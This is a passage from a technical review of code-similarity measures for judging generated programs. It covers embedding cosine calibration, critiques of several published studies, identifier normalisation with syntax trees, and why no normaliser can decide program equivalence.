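| CodeLlama, averaged vectors | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| CodeBERTScore for Java | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, averaged vectors | 0.84 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| StarEncoder, averaged vectors | 0.94 | −2.33 | 0.17 |

A raw score of 0.80 is slightly higher than the score CodeBERTScore gives two Java programs picked at random, but it would be far lower than the score StarEncoder gives a random pair.

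The average cosine between unrelated programs does not show how unusual a score is. If unrelated Java programs average 0.78, a score of 0.80 is ordinary when the standard deviation is 0.03, but four standard deviations above the average when it is 0.005. An evaluator can compare each reference with solutions to other tasks and report the share of those scores that the candidate's score exceeds. These solutions should be in the same language and of similar length, and the evaluator has to repeat the measurement after any change of model, layer or pooling method.

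Rescaling does not change which of two candidates ranks higher, but whitening or subtracting the average vector can. Neither kind of calibration shows what score to expect from a wrong solution to the right task, because the baseline consists of programs for other tasks.

### The study of small transformations

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) examined such wrong programs in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*. They compared 18 similarity measures on text and code. Most of their code came from human solutions to APPS problems. They took solutions that passed the accompanying tests and edited them in two ways.

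Some edits, such as renaming, reformatting or adding code that never runs, kept the behaviour. Others changed it by swapping an operator, for example `+` for `-` or `>` for `<=`, or by altering the control flow. The researchers reran the tests to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. They also paired solutions to different problems, and paired simple solutions with complicated ones for the same problem. More pairs came from Rosetta, a collection of tasks that people have solved in many programming languages.

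The table gives the average cosine for two code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and for OpenAI's general-purpose embedding model text-embedding-3-large:

| Relation between the programs | Pairs | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, light edits | 561 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Same behaviour, simple and complicated version | 342 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Same behaviour, different languages | 1,091 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
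| Different behaviour, altered operator or control flow | 561 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Solutions to different problems | 561 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

CodeBERT's vectors are so close together that even solutions to different problems have an average similarity of 0.97. Calibration would make these scores easier to interpret, but it would not help with the OpenAI model, which already gives unrelated programs a low score of 0.22. That model gives altered programs an average score of 0.87, higher than lightly edited programs that still work and much higher than correct solutions of different complexity. On these averages, any cut-off that accepted those correct solutions would also accept the altered programs. As with token counts, the score depends mainly on how much of the text changes.

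The study also reports a "99.9%" false positive rate for CodeBERT, meaning that programs with different behaviour are scored as similar. This figure appears to be the average cosine for altered programs, 0.999, written as a percentage. Calculating an error rate would require setting a cut-off and counting the pairs above it. The overlap in the table is stronger evidence.

Nikiema and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the similarity of the same pairs directly. Its ratings averaged 0.97 for the light edits and 0.62 for the altered programs. But it gave 0.63 to the simple and complicated versions, so it also hardly distinguished correct alternatives from faulty copies.

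### The claimed advantage of Euclidean distance

Nikiema and colleagues attribute the poor results on code mainly to cosine similarity rather than to the vectors. They report that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors, improves CodeBERT's results by 24 to 66%. If this were right, evaluators could fix much of the problem simply by replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance.

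For vectors of length 1, however, the distance depends on nothing but the cosine:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos = 2 − 2 cos

The distance falls as the cosine rises, so both measures rank all pairs by similarity in the same order. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves this and notes that a search by either measure returns the same neighbours. A cut-off on one measure also has an equivalent on the other, so accepting pairs with a distance below 0.1 is the same as accepting those with a cosine above 0.995.

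The reported gain comes from the way the study measures improvement. These are CodeBERT's average scores, with the distance turned into a similarity:

| | Same behaviour, light edits | Same behaviour, different languages | Different behaviour, altered code | Different problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.966 |
| Score from Euclidean distance | 0.688 | 0.595 | 0.758 | 0.331 |
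| Decrease | 31% | 40% | 24% | 66% |
| 1 / (1 + 7d), with d = √(2 − 2 cos) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The 24% and 66% decreases are for the two groups that should score low. Scores also fell by 31% and 40% for the two groups that should score high, which the study does not count as a loss. The order of the four groups stayed the same. Altered programs were still closest to their originals, and their margin over the correct light edits grew from 0.001 to 0.070.

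The last row of the table shows that a change of scale is enough to produce such numbers. It converts each average cosine to a distance d and applies a simple decreasing function, with the factor 7 chosen to fit. The results are approximate because they start from averages. The formula uses no information beyond the cosine, yet it lowers the scores of the altered programs by about 24% and those of the unrelated programs by about 63%.

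The vectors in the study by Nikiema and colleagues appear to have length 1, because the dot products equal the cosines to three decimals in every group. If so, Euclidean distance adds no information to cosine. The study does not state how it converted distances into scores, so it may have used unscaled vectors for the distance. Even then, the average Euclidean scores separate correct from altered programs no better than the average cosines do. Parupudi compared the two measures on sentences and found Euclidean distance slightly worse than cosine, by 0.0002 in rank correlation for models with well-spread embeddings and 0.006 for models with crowded ones.

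### Can the angle be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study a simple type of recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each item, then predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 1), the predictions are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of each film and halving the second, and doing the opposite for the user, changes the films to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) and the user to (1.5, 2). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 3.75/4.25 ≈ 0.88. Since the predictions are the same, the data can't be used to tell which version is right.

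This freedom exists only under some forms of regularisation, the penalty that training places on large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, stretching does not change the penalty, so the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues add that even a unique cosine may not measure similarity well. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, equally valid stretchings produced very different patterns of similarity between items.

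Their proof covers linear models. They expect but do not prove similar or larger problems in deep networks such as CodeBERT, since training combines several kinds of regularisation across many layers.

Bouhsine replies that the problem is using a measure the model was not trained for. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the coordinates can no longer be stretched freely, because stretching would generally break that condition. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards does not help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. Many contrastive models meet the condition because they compute their loss from vectors scaled to length 1. Masked language modelling does not involve cosines between tokens or programs, so the objection applies more strongly to CodeBERTScore and averaged CodeBERT vectors. Zhou and colleagues' results show that such cosines can still be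 useful, but the evidence for them is only experimental.

Even without the arbitrariness, scores would still depend on what the model has learned to treat as similar. The OpenAI model in Nikiema and colleagues' study gave altered programs higher scores than correct rewrites. OpenAI says it produced its embeddings through contrastive training.

### Newer models and equivalent programs

Sun and colleagues also measured how far a program's vector moves when its text changes but its behaviour does not. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 100 short programs in each of three languages, with five kinds of change at three strengths. They kept 4,500 rewrites that passed 100 tests each. These are the average cosines between original and rewrite for the strongest changes of two kinds:

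| Model | Loops and branches rewritten | Inactive code added | Same-problem search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-Code-3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.985 |
| CodeR | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.504 |
| UniXcoder | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.126 |

Changes to loops and branches moved the embedding vector relatively little in all 14 models. Inactive code, such as a branch that never runs, usually moved it much further, although such code does not affect the program's behaviour. A correct candidate with some useless lines could therefore lose 0.22 in cosine similarity with CodeR and 0.45 with UniXcoder.

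Sun and colleagues conclude that models with good functional search generally react less to rewrites. In the table, however, OpenAI's older model, text-embedding-ada-002, reacted least of these four but found a matching solution in only about half of the searches, while CodeR was the best at search and reacted strongly to inactive code. A high cosine between a program and its rewrite may mean that the model's embeddings reflect the shared function, or only that the model places all programs close together. To tell which, an evaluator needs the same model's cosines between unrelated programs.

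Li and colleagues observe that existing datasets contain few pairs of programs that look alike but do different things. To supply the missing training examples, their system has a language model write variants of a program that cover all four combinations of similar or different text and same or different function. It then runs tests to check whether the behaviour is the same and uses CodeBLEU to judge whether the text is similar. Existing embedding models had difficulty recognising the same function in these pairs. Further training on the new data improved code search, detection of duplicated code and decisions about whether two programs do the same thing. Part of the weakness therefore seems to come from what the models have been trained to tell apart, not from the use of vectors as such.

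## Normalising identifiers with a syntax tree

Renaming a variable does not affect what a program does, but it lowers a token-count score and can move an embedding a long way. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) describes renaming as the simplest example of a superficial change to an algorithm, and an easy one to remove with a syntax tree. Identifier normalisation removes these differences by replacing programmer-chosen names with standard placeholders before the comparison. In the `total` example, it gives the renamed loop a perfect score. However, it does not improve the correct formula's score, and it makes an unrelated program look much more like the reference.

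### The renaming procedure

The tool processes the reference and the candidate separately, following the same steps for each:

1. Parse the program. Python's standard *ast* module builds an abstract syntax tree from Python code, and the tree-sitter library builds similar trees for many languages.
2. Find every place where the program introduces a name, such as a function definition, a parameter, an assignment or the variable of a `for` loop. Record the name's scope, which is the part of the program where it has that meaning.
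3. Link each later use of a name to the declaration it refers to. Leave built-ins such as `range` unchanged, along with imported names and attributes (names that follow a dot, such as `append` in `items.append`).
4. Give each remaining name a numbered placeholder in order of first appearance, and use that placeholder wherever the program refers to the same thing.
5. Print the tree back as source code. With Python's *ast* module, this also standardises the spacing and drops comments. Docstrings, the descriptions that programmers put inside functions, need a separate step because the tree stores them as ordinary strings.
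6. Turn the two printed programs into vectors and compute the cosine.

The reference for `total` becomes:

```python
def func_0(var_0):
    var_1 = 0
    for var_2 in range(var_0 + 1):
        var_1 += var_2
    return var_1
```

Candidate C, the loop with new names, introduces `add_up`, `limit`, `acc` and `k` in the same order, so it becomes exactly the same text.

A tool that also runs the code must keep some of these names. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can recognise which model wrote a program, keeps the names of top-level functions and classes because the tests call them. It also keeps quoted text, including error messages, but removes type annotations.

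### Why search-and-replace is not enough

It may seem simpler to search the text for each name and replace it. The following function shows the problem:

```python
def report(items):
    count = 0
    for item in items:
        count += item.count
    print("count:", count)
    return count
```

Replacing every `count` with `var_1` would also change the attribute in `item.count` and the word inside the printed message. The function would then fail, because the items have no attribute called `var_1`. In a syntax tree, the variable, the attribute and the string are three different kinds of node, so a tool can rename the variable and leave the other two unchanged.

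The same name can also refer to different things. If a function has a parameter `x` and the program also has a variable `x` outside the function, these are two variables, and the parameter shadows the outer one. Search-and-replace gives both the same placeholder, so the program doesn't match an equivalent one whose parameter is named `y`.

Variables can shadow built-ins too. Suppose a candidate matches the reference for `total` except that it uses the variable name `sum` instead of `s`. In Python, `sum` is normally a function that adds up a list. A tool that keeps every name on a fixed list of built-ins would leave `sum` unchanged and call the loop variable `var_1` instead of `var_2`. The token-count cosine would be 0.83, although the programs differ only in one name.

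A tool that uses a syntax tree can still rename tokens it should keep. *TransformCode* (Xian, Huang and colleagues, 2023) renames variables with tree-sitter before training an embedding model on the code. In its Java examples, `this.max` becomes `var4.var1` and `arr.length` becomes `var1.var5`, although `this` is the keyword for the current object and `length` is Java's built-in name for an array's size. Renaming attributes can hide real differences. For example, `text.upper()` and `text.lower()` would both become `var_0.var_1()`, although one converts text to uppercase and the other to lowercase.

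Less common constructions are easy to overlook. The first normaliser in *Style, Not Self* missed the names of nested functions and the parameters of lambdas (small unnamed functions). A later version broke imports inside functions. After each correction, the researchers had to repeat the judgements whose code had changed, 309 of 4,111 the first time and 58 of 5,396 the second.

### Programs that do not parse

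Python's *ast* module produces no tree for code that contains a syntax error. This happened with 4 of the 3,084 solutions in *Style, Not Self*, so the tool removed only their comments and docstrings. Another answer was in Markdown, and the tool had to extract the code block first. Syntax errors are likely to be more common with weaker models or when a length limit cuts off the output.

Xian and colleagues chose Tree-sitter partly because it can build a tree despite syntax errors. But the structure it produces around an error is a guess, so a tool may misclassify some of the names there.

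When the tool can't normalise the candidate, it should compare the candidate with the original reference. Suppose the candidate is a copy of the reference for `total` with one colon missing. The cosine is 0.99 if both programs keep their names, but 0.52 if the tool normalises only the reference, because none of the chosen names match any more. The tool could instead give such a candidate a score of zero. This makes sense for a measure of correctness, since the program can't run, but it ignores how useful an unfinished suggestion may be to a programmer.

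### The example rescored

To see a side effect of the numbering, consider candidate D, which calculates the end of the range in advance:

```python
def total(n):
    m = n + 1
    s = 0
    for i in range(m):
        s += i
    return s
```

D is correct. The table gives the single-token cosine with the reference for D and the earlier programs. The last column uses a different scheme, which replaces every variable name with the same placeholder, `var`.

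| Program | Original names | Numbered placeholders | One placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, `range(n)` (wrong) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| B, formula (correct) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| C, new names (correct) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D, extra variable (correct) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| `longest` (different task) | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Numbered placeholders completely solve the problem with C. Its scores with token pairs and triples also rise to 1.00, from 0.34 and 0.17. The scores of A and B do not change because both already used the reference's names.

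D's score falls because `m` appears second and gets the placeholder `var_1`. This moves `s` to `var_2` and `i` to `var_3`, so the running total in D has the same placeholder as the loop variable in the reference. The dot product drops from 41 to 40, and the cosine from 41/√(40 × 47) = 0.95 to 40/√(40 × 47) = 0.92. In a longer program, one extra variable near the top would change the placeholder number of every variable after it.

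With a single placeholder there are no numbers to shift, and D scores 0.99. But the faulty A also scores 0.99, and the tool can no longer distinguish one variable from another. A candidate that ends with `return i` instead of `return s` would get a perfect score, even with token pairs or triples.

The score of `longest`, which finds the longest word in a list, nearly doubles. Its variables `words`, `best` and `w` are unrelated to `n`, `s` and `i`, but they get the same placeholders, which adds 22 to the dot product. The unrelated program now scores far above the correct formula, 0.88 against 0.65. An evaluator who normalises names therefore has to measure the average score of unrelated programs again.

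Normalisation stops TF-IDF from giving extra weight to unusual names, because `var_0` occurs in almost every normalised program and so gets about as little weight as a bracket.

### Simplifying arithmetic

Some tools also remove differences in how the same calculation is written. *SCOPE* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) translates the steps of solutions to mathematics problems into Python to merge equivalent steps. After renaming the variables, it puts the operands of operations such as addition and multiplication in a fixed order and evaluates expressions that contain only constants. The lines `x = 5 * 3` and `result = 3 * 5` then become identical. In the `total` example, a fixed order would raise the token-pair score of the correct candidate with `range(1 + n)` from 0.86 to 1.00.

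Normalisation made little difference to the final results in *SCOPE*. Xu and colleagues used the merged steps to train a model that grades solutions, and had it choose the best of eight answers to each problem. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 64.9% with normalisation and 64.7% without it.

*DRAMA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses sympy, a Python library for algebra, to multiply out and simplify expressions, so both `(a + b) * (a + b)` and `(a + b) ** 2` become `a**2 + 2*a*b + b**2`.

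The rules of algebra do not always hold in programs. In Python, `+` also joins pieces of text, so `first + last` puts a name in the right order and `last + first` reverses it. A syntax tree usually doesn't show whether the variables hold numbers or text, and a tool that sorts the operands would treat the two expressions as the same. Simplifying `x / x` to `1` hides the error that occurs when `x` is `0`.

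Rounding can also matter. If a is 100000001.0 and b is 100000000.0, then `(a - b) * (a - b)` gives 1, but the expanded form `a*a - 2*a*b + b*b` gives 0 because the computer rounds the large intermediate results. A simplifier would treat the two as equivalent, although only the first gives the right answer.

Simplification can also lower the score of a correct program. Multiplying out `n * (n + 1)` in candidate B gives `n**2 + n`, which no longer contains the `1` that B shared with the reference. B's single-token cosine falls from 0.65 to 0.60. No rule of this kind turns the reference's loop into B's formula, so the main difference between the two programs remains.

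### Similarity and task accuracy in DRAMA

Hu and colleagues apply normalisation to code from agents, which are language-model systems that carry out a task in several steps. Each of their 200 tasks asks an agent to find public data and analyse it, for example to work out which US state has the highest rate of homelessness. The researchers wrote a reference script for each task. They parse the code, rename its variables, simplify the arithmetic and take the cosine of the CodeBERT embeddings. They also report the cosine without normalisation:

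| System | Cosine, original code | Cosine, normalised code | Code that ran | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Research Agent | 0.945 | 0.951 | 94.5% | 12.5% |
| DramaBot | 0.932 | 0.937 | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| WebVoyager | 0.739 | 0.740 | 66.5% | 46.5% |
| Deep Research | 0.735 | 0.735 | 61.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoGPT | 0.328 | 0.156 | 11.0% | 21.5% |

The system with the highest similarity gave the fewest correct answers. DramaBot, which Hu and colleagues built, answered almost seven times as many tasks correctly with a slightly lower similarity. Across the five systems, the normalised cosine correlates at 0.99 with the share of code that ran but only at 0.38 with the share of correct answers. Five systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the cosine seems to reflect mainly how often a system produced code that ran.

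These results do not prove that the OpenAI agent's code was wrong, because an agent could also fail by finding the wrong data, and any use of a blocked website counted as a failure. Hu and colleagues present the similarity scores mainly as a diagnostic check and measure performance by the final answers.

Normalisation changed the cosine by at most 0.006 for four of the five systems, which is not surprising because CodeBERT gives even unrelated programs a high cosine. AutoGPT's score fell by more than half. This may be because much of its code did not parse, since only 11% of it ran.

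Hu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o-mini to rate the programs' similarity, and here normalisation changed the ranking. The OpenAI agent rose from third to first as its rating increased from 0.611 to 0.684, while DramaBot fell from second to third.

### CodeScore-R: normalisation with a retrained model

*CodeScore-R* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines normalisation with a model trained to ignore some harmless changes and detect some harmful ones. The tool first gives a score of 0 to any candidate that does not compile. It then uses tree-sitter to rename functions to `f`, parameters to `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on, and variables to `var_0`, `var_1` and so on. It numbers parameters separately, so an extra local variable does not change their placeholders. The researchers ran the tests on the renamed programs to check that renaming had not broken them.

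The tool next embeds both programs with a retrained version of UniXcoder. It sets the negative coordinates of the vectors to zero, so the cosine cannot fall below 0. It then scores a cosine above 0.5 as 1 and any other as 0.

For the retraining, Yang and colleagues made equivalent versions of programs, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or `a += b` into `a = a + b`. They also made mutants, which are copies with a small change such as `+` in place of `-`. Contrastive training then moved the vectors of equivalent versions closer together and those of mutants further away. Ordinary contrastive training rarely includes such faulty copies.

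Yang and colleagues tested the result on programs by ChatGPT, one for each task. The tasks were the 164 HumanEval problems in Python, a Java version of them, and 200 translations in each direction between the two languages. They compared each score with the test result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and averaged the absolute differences. The table shows this error for two of the four groups, before and after normalisation:

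| Measure | HumanEval, Python: original names | Only candidate normalised | Both normalised | Java to Python: original names | Only candidate normalised | Both normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.498 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.347 | 0.718 | 0.340 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.432 | 0.508 | 0.405 | 0.220 | 0.449 | 0.211 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.316 | 0.151 | 0.273 | 0.149 |
| CodeScore-R | | | 0.287 | | | 0.125 |
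| Score of 1 for every program | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

Normalising both programs improved the older measures only slightly. The names probably already matched fairly well, since the generation tasks specify the function and its parameters, and a translator can copy names from the original program. Normalising only the candidate made all three measures clearly worse, as in the example with the missing colon.

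CodeScore-R has the lowest error of the similarity measures that Yang and colleagues tested. The last row, which does not come from their study, shows the error of a tool that calls every program correct. ChatGPT's programs passed the tests on 71.3% of the Python problems, so this tool would be wrong 28.7% of the time, the same error as CodeScore-R. The two are also equal on the Java problems, at 0.317. CodeScore-R does slightly better on the translations, with an error of 0.125 instead of 0.135 into Python and 0.175 instead of 0.195 into Java.

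The published precision and recall make it possible to work out which mistakes CodeScore-R made:

| Task | Wrong programs | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 47 | 31 | 16 |
| HumanEval, Java | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Python to Java | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| Java to Python | 27 | 24 | 1 |

Overall, it accepted 129 of the 165 wrong programs. On the two sets of HumanEval problems, half of the programs it rejected were correct.

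CodeScore-R did much better with mutants. When Yang and colleagues changed operators in the translations from Java to Python, its average score fell from 0.980 to 0.371, while the average CodeBERTScore barely changed, from 0.966 to 0.960. The changes followed the same rules as the mutants used in training, and the compiler check caught some that no longer compiled. The model had therefore learned to recognise this kind of error, but it still missed most of ChatGPT's own errors.

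The results also depend on setting negative coordinates to zero. Without this step, the error on the Python problems was 0.354, higher than the error from calling every program correct.

### How much embedding models rely on names

Code search shows more directly how much embedding models rely on names. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,245 C and C++ functions from public projects with an English description that avoids the names used in the code. An embedding model had to find the right function for each description, first with the original names in the code, then with the names replaced by placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b`, and finally with them replaced by random strings.

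The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100. A search scores 100 if the right function comes first, 50 if it comes second and 33 if it comes third. The first group of functions uses only standard data types, while the second also uses types that the project defines.

| Model | Standard types: original | Placeholders | Random | Custom types: original | Placeholders | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
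| Voyage-Code-3 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| OASIS | 86.5 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 88.3 | 68.9 | 60.2 |
| Nomic-emb-code | 86.2 | 84.0 | 72.8 | 91.6 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 80.2 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 81.7 | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| CodeT5+ | 58.8 | 40.2 | 29.5 | 46.7 | 15.7 | 11.3 |

In the first group, placeholders lower the three best models' scores by less than 3 points. These models can evidently recognise what many short functions do without descriptive names. Scores drop much more in the second group, where the tool also replaced the names of the project's own types. Random strings lower scores more than placeholders do, perhaps because a placeholder such as `func_a` still shows that the name belongs to a function.

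Wang and colleagues also measured how far each function's embedding moved after the renaming. The distance had little to do with the code's length or complexity. It depended more on how much of the text was changed names, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.76 for placeholders.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for Python in *OASIS*. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a mean reciprocal rank of 70.8 on an ordinary search test and 46.8 on AdvTest, which uses code with altered names. Their own model, OASIS, scored 73.7 and 57.3. The two tests have different sets of functions to search, so renaming may not account for the whole difference.

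Gao and colleagues give an example of the problem, a search for code to "Get a parameter from a layer in the network". The right function is called `find`, but two wrong ones, `getParameter` and `get_layer_output`, share more words with the request. They trained OASIS to make such distinctions using pairs of descriptions and functions from the same project, each labelled with how well the two matched.

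Training on renamed code can help, but not reliably. When Wang and colleagues trained CodeT5+ further on code with placeholder names, the gap between its scores for original and placeholder names shrank from 18.7 to 1.8 points for functions with standard types, but only from 31.0 to 22.0 for those with custom types. The same training lowered OASIS's score for finding functions with custom types and placeholder names from 68.9 to 53.3.

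Normalisation removes informative names as well as misleading ones. A function called `IsDigit` probably checks whether a character is a digit, so its name is useful to a search tool. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) treats placeholders as a neutral case between informative names and misleading names taken from other programs.

This loss matters less when a tool compares two programs than when it compares a program with a description, because the remaining code can still match. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, CodeBERTScore became slightly more accurate when placeholders replaced the names in both programs, even though its model was trained on code with ordinary names. But the improvement on the Python problems was only from 0.324 to 0.316, so even there the names explained little of the disagreement with the tests.

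## Why correct programs can score low

Normalising names leaves the structure of a program unchanged, and two correct programs can differ in almost all of it. Suppose the task is to find out whether a list contains any item more than once. The reference uses Python's `set`, a collection that keeps only one copy of each item:

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    return len(set(xs)) != len(xs)
```

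If the set is smaller than the list, something occurred twice. The candidate goes through the list and keeps a record of earlier items:

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    seen = []
    for x in xs:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.append(x)
    return False
```

With single-token counts, the brackets contribute 16 to the dot product, `xs` 6, the colon 3, `return` 2, and `def` and the function name 1 each. The cosine is 29 / √(51 × 58) = 0.53. Renaming doesn't change the score, because the only names with a counterpart in the other program already match.

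The function `longest` performs a different task from this reference: it finds the longest word in a list. After renaming, its cosine with the reference is 0.66 for single tokens, 0.41 for token pairs and 0.90 for node types. The correct candidate scores lower on all three count vectors, at 0.53, 0.32 and 0.89.

Whether the two duplicate finders are equivalent depends on the allowed inputs. For numbers and text they always agree. For `[[1], [1]]`, a list of lists, the candidate returns `True`, but the reference stops with an error because lists are not hashable and so cannot be stored in a Python set. The candidate handles this input better than the reference. On a list of 100,000 different numbers, however, the candidate makes about 5 billion comparisons and could exceed a time limit.

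### Kinds of structural variation

Programmers also choose algorithms, libraries, control flow and how to divide a program into functions. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) lists all of these as sources of variation. The next table shows how much each kind of choice changes a count vector. All the rewrites are correct, and all scores are cosines after renaming with numbered placeholders. Each of the first five rows compares a rewrite of `total` with its reference, the loop that adds the numbers from 0 to n.

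| Difference | Single tokens | Token pairs | Node types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: the formula instead of the loop | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Recursion: `n + total(n - 1)`, with 0 for n = 0 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Library call: `sum(range(n + 1))` | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Helper: a separate function `add(a, b)` does the addition | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Input check: an error message if n is negative | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
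| Data structure: a set for `seen` in the duplicate loop | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Order: two independent lines change places | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| *For comparison: faulty candidate A,* `range(n)` | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Using a new algorithm, recursion or a library call lowers all three scores, because each replaces the loop and most of its variables. The token-pair score falls with every kind of difference, and every correct rewrite scores lower on it than faulty candidate A, which scores 0.93. The node-type score barely changes when a rewrite adds a helper function or an input check, since these mostly add more nodes of the same common types.

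The row for order compares two versions of a function that computes the minimum and maximum of a list on separate lines, then subtracts one from the other. Swapping the lines leaves all the single-token counts unchanged. Renaming slightly lowers the token-pair score, from 0.94 to 0.91, because the two variables exchange placeholders. The position of a helper function matters for the same reason. The table assumes that `add` comes after `total`. If `add` comes first, it gets the lowest placeholder numbers, and the scores fall to 0.79 for single tokens and 0.45 for token pairs.

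Embedding scores are less predictable. An input check that no allowed input triggers is similar to the inactive code that Sun and colleagues tested, so it may lower a candidate's score more than a rewritten loop would. A larger restructuring can also lower the score a lot, as it did when Nikiema and colleagues compared simple and complicated solutions.

These differences are normal between programs written independently. Wagner et al. (2016), in *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?*, collected 2,800 accepted solutions, half in Java and half in C, to 14 programming contest problems. They ran two tools that detect copied code and can ignore changes to names and layout. For whole programs, the tools matched none of the Java pairs and at most 1.3% of the C pairs. Even when also allowed to tolerate small additions and deletions, the better tool found a matching part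 in fewer than 12% of pairs.

The researchers then examined a random sample of the unmatched pairs by hand and found that the algorithms differed in 86% of pairs, the libraries in 79% and the data structures in 69%. The 86% includes pairs with only small variations in how the algorithm was written, but the two programs in a typical Java pair had no similarity in their algorithms.

Even very short pieces of code can be written in different ways. In the bachelor's thesis *Beyond the Exact Match*, Van der Giessen (2026) had a language model write the assertions for 177 Java tests. In 93 cases, the model's assertions caught exactly the same mutants as the human-written ones, but in 41 of these the code was different. Eight of the 41 divided the checks up differently, five put them in another order, and four used an equivalent library method, such as `first()` instead of `get(0)`. However, catching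 the same mutants does not prove that two sets of assertions are equivalent, and six of the pairs used different input values.

### Why no normaliser can remove every difference

No normaliser for a general-purpose programming language can guarantee that two programs become the same text if and only if they behave alike. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Giving the same results as the reference is such a property.

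The following candidate shows why:

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    other_program()
    return len(set(xs)) != len(xs)
```

Suppose `other_program` prints nothing and changes nothing that the function uses. The candidate then gives the same answers as the reference if `other_program` finishes, and never returns if it runs forever. A tool that could always determine whether the two are equivalent could therefore also determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check.

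The theorem rules out one procedure that works for all programs. It does not rule out an answer for a particular pair or a restricted class:

- If there are few possible inputs, a tool can try them all. A function of three true-or-false values has eight. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion, which is still possible for fast code, but with two such integers there are about 18 billion billion.
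- If both programs only add, subtract and multiply exact integers, a tool can multiply out the expressions and compare the coefficients.
- If the programs have no loops and use integers of a fixed size, a solver can search for an input on which they differ. The same method works for loops up to a chosen number of passes but leaves longer runs unchecked.
- A person or a theorem prover can prove that one particular pair is equivalent. For `total`, if the formula is right for n − 1, the loop's next step gives (n − 1)n/2 + n = n(n + 1)/2, so it is also right for n.

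Tools can also compare two programs by running them on random inputs. Matching outputs, however many, do not prove that the programs are equivalent, though one mismatch on an allowed input proves that they differ. Wagner et al. describe an early tool that used this approach to find many equivalent fragments in the Linux kernel. *Challenges of the Dynamic Detection of Functionally Similar Code Fragments* (2018) reports that researchers who tried it on Java could not tell whether it would work in practice. One difficulty is that two fragments may do the same calculation but take their input in different data structures. Wagner et al. also tried a tool that combines testing with symbolic execution, which works through a program with symbols in place of input values, but it found only one of the equivalent pairs in their collection.

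Another response is to relax the definition. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) acknowledges that identical functionality is undecidable in general and instead asks human judges whether two fragments "achieve the same result or perform the same task". This works for sorting code into groups but is too loose for functional correctness, because a judge could reasonably say that faulty candidate A performs the same task as the reference for `total`.

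### How the choice of reference changes the score

If there are several correct ways to write a program, the score depends on which one the evaluator chose as the reference. Mathur, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *VISION*, give an example from an assistant that turns spoken or typed requests into Python commands for an X-ray instrument. The request was to scan a range of angles with an exposure time of half a second. The programs from two language models and two of the reference solutions all loop over the angles and call `measure` at each one. They would make the same measurements and differ only in these details:

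| Program | Loop variable | Spaces around the plus sign | Argument of `measure` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | `angle` | yes | `exposure_time=0.5` |
| Reference 2 | `th` | no | `0.5` |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | `theta` | yes | `exposure_time=0.5` |
| Mistral-NeMo | `th` | no | `exposure_time=0.5` |

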